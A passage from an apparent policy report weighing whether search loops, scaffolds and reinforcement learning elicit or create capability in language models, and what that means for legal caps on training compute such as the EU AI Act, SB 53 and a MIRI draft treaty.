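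Programs had to describe the distribution on a grid of 5,000 points. Qwen3-Coder-30B, running on a laptop, reached 0.3816 after 600 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open model, reached 0.3876, also after 600 attempts. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, reached 0.3872. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.3897 within about 100 attempts on a finer grid of 20,000 points, then did not improve for 17 rounds.

The best program in the newer Qwen model's first round scored only 0.351, similar to the older Qwen model's, so its final score came from the search. Claude Opus 5 was already near its final level in the first round. Both sides of the dispute can use this result, because the search loop improved on the smaller model's first answers, but on this problem it only brought that model to a level that a better-trained model reached almost from the beginning.

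In the first round, before receiving any feedback, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program that slightly beat the published result for the problem of placing 16 points. Every later valid attempt gave the same value. Ono Filho says the loop verified this construction rather than discovering it. The earlier results were public by then, so the model may have learned the method from its training data.

Refinements to the loop also mattered less with the stronger model. Ono Filho had the model keep a short notebook, name the main obstacle and avoid repeating earlier constructions. On nine problems, Qwen3-Coder-30B closed 64 per cent of the gap between the starting program and the best known result with all three refinements, and 44 per cent with none. The median gain was under five percentage points, and the overall result was statistically borderline. With Claude Opus 5, the refinements changed the beat-the-average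 score by at most 0.001.

A further experiment with the 30-billion-weight model compared supplying an idea in words with supplying code for it. When Ono Filho described the structure of the best known construction, the average result over three runs fell from 0.352 to 0.327, because the model followed the description but implemented it poorly. When the loop started from crude code for that structure, which scored 0.273, it reached an average of 0.358. When it started from better code, which already scored 0.374, it reached 0.375, so nearly all of that result came from the person who wrote the code.

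Most of these comparisons rest on single runs of one problem, and other experiments don't rank the models consistently. In *CodeEvolve*, Qwen3-Coder-30B beat Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 models on circle packing and both autocorrelation problems, while Gemini did better on the rest. For 26 circles, Qwen passed AlphaEvolve's score for about $6, while the Gemini run cost about $35.

### How to divide the credit

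These findings can't be turned into percentages that add up to 100, because the parts depend on one another. In the ten-improvement example, the loop fails completely if it lacks either the evaluator or a model that can find each step. Experiments can only measure the effect of replacing one part while leaving the others alone.

By that measure, the model and the human set-up often matter more than the design of the loop. A weaker model may need hundreds of attempts to reach a result that a stronger one writes in its first round. A better formulation of the problem can improve the best result available to every search method. The loop adds most when the model can't reach a good answer in one attempt but can find a series of improvements that the evaluator can detect. Comparisons with independent sampling can't measure the evaluator's full contribution, because independent sampling also uses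 the evaluator to choose the best sample.

A larger budget helps only when nothing else is limiting the search. Beck and colleagues saw a particularly large improvement when they let each program run for 20 seconds instead of 5. But on beat-the-average, tripling the running time to 60 seconds improved Claude Opus 5's result by only 0.0002. Ono Filho later attributed that plateau mainly to the grid, because a finite grid can't represent the infinitely fine detail that the best known value requires.

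The elicitation view explains the results that strong models reached in their first round or through independent sampling. The creation view better explains the results on the Heilbronn problem and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where loops kept a clear lead even after counting their extra tokens, though the experiments establish that lead only at the budgets tested. Close comparisons can depend on whether the budget is counted in attempts or tokens. On Cloudcast with GPT-5 mini, the loop OpenEvolve was 2 per cent ahead of independent sampling at equal attempts and 1 per cent behind at equal tokens. These differences are too small to establish which was better.

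The better bound for the uncertainty inequality fits neither view well. Independent sampling could reach it, so a search loop wasn't necessary, but no method found it until people had changed the problem. That change was the decisive contribution in this case, and it came from outside both the weights and the search.

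## What changing the weights adds

Proponents of the elicitation view usually say that frozen-weight methods bring out what a model can already do, while training gives it new abilities. Ono Filho's experiments fit this contrast, since a better-trained model found almost immediately what a weaker one found only after a long search. But some training may also only bring out existing abilities. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning, which drove much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

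### How a model learns from its own attempts

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.4.

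If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the program learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is most likely to happen on the problems a model most needs to learn from. This is a reason to expect that reinforcement learning mostly elicits latent capability, since it can only reward solutions the model has already written. But it doesn't prove a limit, because practice on easier problems may make a first success on harder ones more likely.

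### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

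To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance on the first to 90 per cent and cuts the chance on the second to 0.1 per cent. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5 to about 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model has only a 23 per cent chance of solving the second. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

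Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone choosing at random would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it answered correctly. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The base models also overtook their further-trained versions on the programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing.

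Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from their base models and are limited by them. They also found that training doesn't bring out all of the base model's ability. With six reinforcement-learning algorithms, the trained model's score with one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, was an exception. A distilled model with 7 billion weights scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each was given, because the stronger model's solutions contain information that the smaller model's own attempts do not.

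### Longer training and harder problems

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found that a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, could solve some problems that its base model could not.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, later tested these models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. The first version of the trained model kept its lead on three types of puzzle even at the highest number of attempts. But across 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On leg-counting puzzles, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40 per cent of the puzzles and the trained model 30 per cent.

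These results contradict the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' claim, since training did enable models to solve some problems they couldn't solve before at the budgets tested. They also show that the same training can make models unable to solve other problems at those budgets.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of training a model to do what the base model could not. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming notation for the game and wrote new puzzles, so a model could not have seen the solutions in training. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

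Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the advantage formula predicts. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Fully correct programs were still very rare after this stage, but they were now common enough for pass-or-fail training to reinforce them. When the researchers switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly, until the model solved the whole family of puzzles.

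Sun and colleagues see this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the base model could not carry out. If all 12,800 of the base model's attempts on the 100 test puzzles failed, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,300, though not necessarily zero. Going from that rate to reliable success is a large improvement for any ordinary number of attempts per puzzle.

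Search loops use the same kind of partial credit that made this possible, but training stored the progress in the weights instead of in the next prompt. The trained model could then solve new puzzles of the same type directly, whereas a search loop would have to start over on each one unless it saved notes from earlier puzzles.

Cai and colleagues used a teacher model to get past the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's reach or just beyond it. The teacher wrote solutions to 20 of these. The model trained on these solutions before doing ordinary reinforcement learning on a suitable range of problems.

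Across five models, this raised pass@256 on competition mathematics by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved. Some of the information came from the teacher, so it is hard to say how much of the gain to credit to reinforcement learning. But 20 worked solutions per round is little outside help for a gain this large.

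### Familiar problems and problems just out of reach

The two sides may have reached different conclusions because they tested different kinds of problem. To investigate this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied reinforcement learning with problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which mostly rules out lucky guesses.

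On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but never raised pass@128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on standard mathematics and programming tests, which cover material common in pretraining data.

Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the useful range the model's "edge of competence".

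Another experiment varied what the model had seen before reinforcement learning. The researchers presented the same arithmetic in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. Pretraining included only the simplest problems in the second setting. When these problems made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the second setting, but at 1 per cent it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning therefore extended what the model could do, but only when pretraining had included enough simple problems in the second setting.

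The models in this study had only 100 million weights and had trained only on arithmetic problems, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large models. Other experiments support the general pattern. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve several small algebra problems in a row, using each result in the next. If a model had already trained on two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. However, the paper cites an earlier study which found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had.

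*OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on separate mathematical skills, but usually not on problems that required combining them. On problems that needed a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. Sun and colleagues likewise found that their trained models handled harder versions of familiar programming tasks but mostly failed on tasks that needed a different approach.

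### How small a change can be enough

If training only brings out an existing ability, a very small change to the weights might be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested this by training only a small, randomly chosen set of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the difference in performance between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent of it.

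Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights hold only 400 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of text. That is far too little to describe how to solve a wide range of problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the other weights. The researchers suggest that the number of weights needed could help distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. But their percentages are relative to what full fine-tuning achieved, and don't show that a few weights would be enough for an ability that takes much more training to acquire.

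In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside a 1.5-billion-weight model during training on mathematics. They used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Most features hardly changed. The ones that grew most were linked to arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas, while some features linked to the content of the problem weakened.

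The researchers then added the strengthened features to the base model's internal activity, without changing its weights. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5 per cent. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Short training had therefore mainly taught the model to present answers in a form the grading program could read. Another 2,000 training steps did improve its mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

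They also checked whether the base model could already solve the problems that were newly solved after training. With a related model, they found 29 school mathematics problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. This is good evidence of elicitation, but only for fairly easy problems, since a single random attempt by the base model was correct 23.5 per cent of the time on average.

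Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a model with 4 billion weights on harder problems from four years of AIME. Reinforcement learning had raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then ran the base and trained models side by side. They let the base model write except where the two models preferred different tokens, about 4 per cent of the time, and there they used the trained model's choice. This was enough to reach 18.4 per cent.

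Those few tokens are hard to replace with a simple rule. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent. But forcing it to write "Wait" at points where the trained model often did so lowered accuracy to 4.5 per cent. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Power sampling brought no consistent improvement on these problems. Training had apparently improved the choice of tokens at certain points, and the base model could already generate the rest of the solution.

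With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, so this judgement did not widen the range of problems the trained model could solve. The combination of the two models solved 67.5 per cent, significantly more than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can teach useful choices but also make a model's answers less varied, and that this loss of variety can hide the benefit when a model gets many attempts.

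### Frozen and changing weights on the same tasks

*GEPA* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a frozen-weight method beats training on the same task, which we would not expect if training created capability and frozen-weight methods only elicited it. GEPA is a search loop in which a model reads records of earlier attempts, including error messages and evaluator comments, and uses them to write a better prompt. The loop keeps several prompts that each work best on some of the examples, so that it does not settle too early on one approach. On tasks such as answering questions from several documents, the resulting prompts beat GRPO, which trains the weights, by up to about 20 percentage points, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

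One reason may be that GEPA gets more information from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, while an error message can show what went wrong and where. GEPA depends on the model already being able to understand such messages, so elicitation could explain part of the result. The comparison also doesn't show what reinforcement learning would achieve with a much larger budget.

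Changing the weights gives an advantage on open mathematical problems. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop similar to AlphaEvolve that can also train its model on the evaluator's scores during the search. With a model of only 8 billion weights, it set what were then records for circle packing and one of the autocorrelation inequalities. Across two models and four problems, the version that trained during the search consistently beat the version with frozen weights. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not trained on, so they had learned something more general than the answer to one problem.

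*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, which does the same with gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. Its training method favours a single excellent solution over good average performance, because a record only has to be found once. It set records on most of the problems the researchers tried, in mathematics, programming for graphics processors and biology, for a few hundred dollars per problem. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, where lower is better, it reached 0.380876, while Beck and colleagues' simple frozen loop reached 0.380898. The models and budgets were different, so this small gap is weak evidence of how much training adds, but it shows that a frozen loop can come very close to the result of a method that trains.

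In these systems, the evaluator supplies the same kind of information whether or not the weights change. A loop with frozen weights can use only what fits into its next prompt, while training can also combine information from thousands of attempts without putting them back in the prompt. This difference probably matters most in long searches.

### What a new generation of models adds

The studies of reinforcement learning mostly train small models, for a few weeks at most. A new generation of models also changes the pretraining, data and network design. These changes add far more to the weights than a short round of fine-tuning does, but developers rarely publish enough detail to separate their effects.

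On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Unlike AlphaEvolve, which searched for objects that a program could score, the model wrote proofs, and partial progress on a proof is much harder to score automatically.

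These results are strong evidence that new weights can make an elaborate search loop unnecessary. They don't show that the model found its answers quickly, because one prompt can start very long written reasoning. They also don't show what an older model would have achieved with the same prompts and compute.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares generations more directly in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). It reports that these two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The newer models worked without human help, but their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

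GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so it did not need an enormous budget to succeed. A better scaffold or many more attempts might have let GPT-5.6 Sol pass the test too. But for anyone with an ordinary budget, going from never succeeding to always succeeding is a new capability, and it came with a new generation of models.

### Where the line between eliciting and creating falls

Whether a method changes the weights does not determine whether it elicits capability or creates it. Training 100 weights, or doing a short round of reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics, mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. A grammar book in the prompt or an evaluator in a search loop can give a frozen model information that was never in its weights. Distillation and staged training on Manufactoria also go beyond elicitation, because a teacher or an evaluator supplies something the model's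 ordinary attempts did not.

Where the information comes from is therefore a better guide to whether a method elicits or creates capability than where it ends up. A method that only reweights a model's likely answers will mostly elicit capability, while one that brings in outside knowledge or preserves rare partial progress can extend what the system can do. Many methods do some of both, and the result also depends on the budget. Under the four-part definition, ordinary reinforcement learning can create a capability for someone who can make only one attempt, but not for someone who can make hundreds and check them.

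Changing the weights still has practical advantages that are hard to match with frozen-weight methods. The improvement stays with the model, takes up no room in the prompt and applies to new problems without another search. Weights can also store far more than a prompt can hold. This helps explain why a new generation of models can do in one run what an older one could do only with an elaborate system around it, or could not do at all on any budget that anyone tried.

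## Whether a limit on training still bounds capability

The reasoning behind a training cap is that if new generations of models bring the largest gains, limiting the computation used to train them should hold back what AI can do. Laws and draft treaties measure this computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) approximate the total for a large language model as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations.

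Regulators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can estimate it before training, outsiders may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets, and a high threshold affects only the companies that spend the most.

### Three claims behind a training cap

For a given computation budget, a model's weights only partly determine its capability ceiling, meaning the best performance anyone could get from it. Connecting the model to a solver program, for example, raises its ceiling for solving a Rubik's Cube. Nobody can try every scaffold, so tests only show that the ceiling is at least as high as the best result so far.

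*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a counterexample to the stronger claim that weights fix a ceiling on capability however much compute is used at inference. The final network of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves directly, which is professional level. When the same network was used with a search program to look ahead, the rating was 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so a test of the network alone would have missed its most important ability, which was superhuman play with search.

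The most important question for policy is whether capping training would stop capability from growing. It would not necessarily do so, even if weights fix a ceiling, because a cap limits only the number of operations used in training. Better training methods can produce better weights from the same number of operations, and better scaffolds can then get more out of those weights. The weaker claim that a cap keeps capability below what it would otherwise have been is much easier to defend.

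### What a fivefold gain does to a cap

Compute-equivalent gain measures how much a method could effectively raise a cap on training compute. If a model trained with C operations reaches a given score with the method, and a model of the same family would need an estimated C′ training operations to reach that score without it, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey found gains above 5 for most methods and above 20 for some, but it predates today's reasoning models and is now mainly of historical interest. It also mixes methods that leave the weights unchanged with methods that retrain them, usually for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. The table gives some of the survey's estimates.

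| Method | Does it train weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | Above 26 on one group of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| An agent that plans, tries and revises programs | No | Above 10 on a programming test | About 80 times higher |
| Practice at using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Yes | Above 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
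| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Yes, in the second model | Above 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times higher |
| Training to follow instructions | Yes | Above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | Unchanged |

If a law caps training at 10²⁵ operations and somebody then finds a scaffold with a gain of 5, a model at the cap with the scaffold will perform like a plain model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations on the tasks where that gain holds. Lawmakers would have to lower the cap to 2 × 10²⁴ to hold models with the scaffold to the level that plain models reach at 10²⁵. Ord cites an estimate that the computation used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so a gain of 5 equals about one year of growth at that rate.

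This calculation can easily mislead. More training tends to improve a model at nearly every task, while many of these methods help with only one kind, as the last row of the table shows. Gains may not multiply, since two methods that each have a gain of 5 may correct the same mistakes and together achieve far less than 25. Gains can also change with model size. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, usually helps larger models more, so a gain measured on a small model may be wrong for a model at the cap.

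Sometimes C′ doesn't exist. No amount of extra training would tell a model which way up a particular scrambled cube is, so the compute-equivalent gain of a camera is undefined for that task. The same is probably true of written reasoning on long lists of swaps. The measure works best for methods whose effect more training could also have produced, and worst for methods that add something training can't supply. Methods of the second kind are also the biggest problem for the argument that a limit on training bounds capability.

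Later estimates are in the same range. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* still used the 2023 survey and gave the typical gain as about fivefold. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a gain of about tenfold on three tests of science and mathematics for reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer. That gain combines extra training with extra computation per answer, so not all of it comes from frozen-weight methods.

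### Trading training for inference

The most general way to get more capability under a limit on training is to spend more computation on each answer. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson studied several techniques for trading training computation against computation per answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce training computation by a factor of about 10, while each answer takes 10 to 100 times as much computation.

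Ruiloba Portilla checked this rule against public test results from newer models, in a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted a treaty with a training cap. On GPQA, the science test, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent, while the best trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports that making up for a tenfold reduction in training takes about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Both figures fit the 2023 rule.

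Counting tokens also overstates how much computation the smaller model needs, because each of its tokens usually takes less. If the larger model has three times as many weights, producing 14 times as many tokens with the smaller one takes about five times as much computation as the larger model uses.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many answers somebody needs. Suppose the larger model takes 10¹⁴ operations to produce an answer, and the smaller model needs 25 times as many to match it. Training the smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but each answer takes an extra 2.4 × 10¹⁵. The smaller model therefore uses fewer operations in total for the first 3.75 billion answers. A service that answers a billion requests a day would pass that number in four days, but somebody who wants to design one weapon or solve one mathematical problem never would. A cap on training therefore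 does least to limit people who need only a few very good answers.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined what this means for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and the later report that discusses AlphaGo Zero. If inference can replace training, a model below a legal threshold might perform like one far above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference. The model would need about 16,000 times as much at Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, so the two roughly agree on the rate, but they disagree about how far inference can replace training.

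Ruiloba Portilla found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every half-year studied, and that models with more training scored higher at every token budget. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* likewise says that trading training for inference usually works only over a few orders of magnitude. On this evidence, a 10²⁴ model probably couldn't reach the 10²⁷ level by writing more tokens. Ord accepts that current techniques often reach a plateau, but replies that companies keep finding ways to delay it. OpenAI's o3, for instance, could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest earlier reasoning model.

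The evidence for a plateau comes from single runs of each model and leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, so we can infer little from it about search loops such as AlphaEvolve. Scores on these tests can't go above 100 per cent, so some levelling off is inevitable. Models with more training may also be newer or have better data, and the training computation for most closed models is an estimate.

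A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times as much training computation and scored higher at every token budget. Extra tokens raised its score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, about five times as fast as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test, extra tokens helped the smaller model more. This suggests that extra tokens are the poorest substitute for training on the hardest tasks, which would help a cap on training limit capability. However, two models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

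### How capability could grow under a cap

Better scaffolds are the most obvious way to increase capability under a limit on training, because they require no training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows that some of what a scaffold adds can't be trained into the same kind of network. For example, if a model can only say whether there is a direct flight between two cities, a scaffold that calls it many times and remembers the answers can work out whether any chain of flights connects them. Under a widely believed conjecture, no network with a fixed number of layers can answer every question of this sort in a single run. In the paper's experiments with small models and simple scaffolds, the scaffolded model also clearly beat a student model trained on records of the scaffold's work.

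The proof is about single runs, and written reasoning could give the student the extra steps it lacks. A short conventional program could find the flights too. But the result rules out one argument for a cap, which is that training the same network for longer could have achieved whatever a scaffold can do.

How much a scaffold helps also depends on which model writes it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself improved its results, but scaffolds written by stronger models improved them much more. Under a cap on new training, today's strongest models could still write scaffolds for smaller ones unless the cap also restricted their use. The best scaffolds in that study relied partly on regularities in the test questions, so the gains might not carry over to less predictable work.

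Larger inference budgets can also raise capability under a limit on training, and they are getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used group of tests has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain, since other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Part of the fall in cost comes from newly trained models that do the same work with fewer weights or tokens, and a strict cap on training would slow that part.

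Stored notes can accumulate for as long as people use a system. ASPIRE's library of robot skills improved its performance without adding to any count of training operations. Notes are also easy to copy, so one group's discoveries can improve every system that uses a similar model. However, very large libraries are harder for a model to use.

More efficient training is probably the most powerful route to greater capability under a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ operations, after three years developers could train a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same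 estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Test results show the same trend. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older models trained with the same amount of computation. But some improvements would help only under certain kinds of limit. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent by arranging the same calculations more efficiently, which would help under a limit on money or chip-hours but not under a limit on the number of operations.

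A cap on each training run also doesn't restrict experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. Much of the extra would have gone into experiments, which developers use to find ways to train with less computation.

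The routes can also build on one another. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer uses a large inference budget to get better answers from a model, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and then repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In October 2025 Ord knew of no laboratory that had made the cycle work for language models, and thought it might stall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla considers the cycle a more serious threat to training caps than inference at the time of use, because cheap inference makes the training data cheap. If the cycle works, it makes the temporary gains from frozen-weight methods permanent by training them into the weights.

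### Why a cap would still bind

The model still matters in all of these routes. In the same search loop, a stronger model could reach in its first round what a weaker one needed hundreds of attempts to find, and in the UK's simulated network GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Scaffolds and budgets would improve uncapped models too, so a capped model with a good scaffold might surpass earlier frontier models and still be well behind what developers would have built without the cap.

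Search loops also need an evaluator, and nobody has a quick automatic test of whether a business strategy will work or a new drug is safe. On such tasks, more search mostly produces more answers that nobody can rank. But some dangerous tasks do have good evaluators. An attacker can tell immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded.

Inference cost matters most for widespread use. If each answer takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. Ord points out that this would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems, which might cost more to run than human workers. A cap on training might therefore delay mass automation by years but do little to stop a well-funded group from getting one exceptional result.

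Running in a search loop, gpt-oss-20b beat a published record for circle packing, a task with an excellent evaluator. According to Ruiloba Portilla's data, the model's training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. That is below even the 10²⁴ limit that MIRI's researchers propose, which is one of the strictest proposed caps. The record is far from general superhuman ability, but it shows that a cap of this size would not prevent all new results.

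### What the rules actually limit

The European Union and California set thresholds that trigger duties, but no law now in force in either place caps training. These thresholds can therefore work with a much looser link between training and capability than a ban could. The strictest proposal is the draft treaty by MIRI's researchers, which no country has adopted.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
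|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, together with a test of the developer's revenue | The developer has to meet transparency requirements |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²³ for post-training, 10²⁴ for any training | Training is banned |

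The EU's threshold covers all the training a model has received. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates private training data with a model must include the computation used to generate it, even for examples it later discards. Much of Ord's cycle would therefore count. However, the developer can leave out the computation that trained the teacher model, so a laboratory that trained a new student in each round could keep each student's total fairly low. Experiments that only teach the researchers something don't count either.

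The computation that customers use once the model is on sale does not count either. If another company modifies the model, the guidelines generally treat the result as a new model only when the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. If the original figure is not public, the company should use a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Few fine-tuned models would qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A new scaffold takes no training, so it would never meet this test, however much capability it added.

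The European Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of designated models must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use, and under the law's accompanying code of practice, they should take inference into account. These provisions address capability gains from frozen-weight methods better than the threshold does, but only if somebody notices the gains.

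The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Its new powers include evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The law will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

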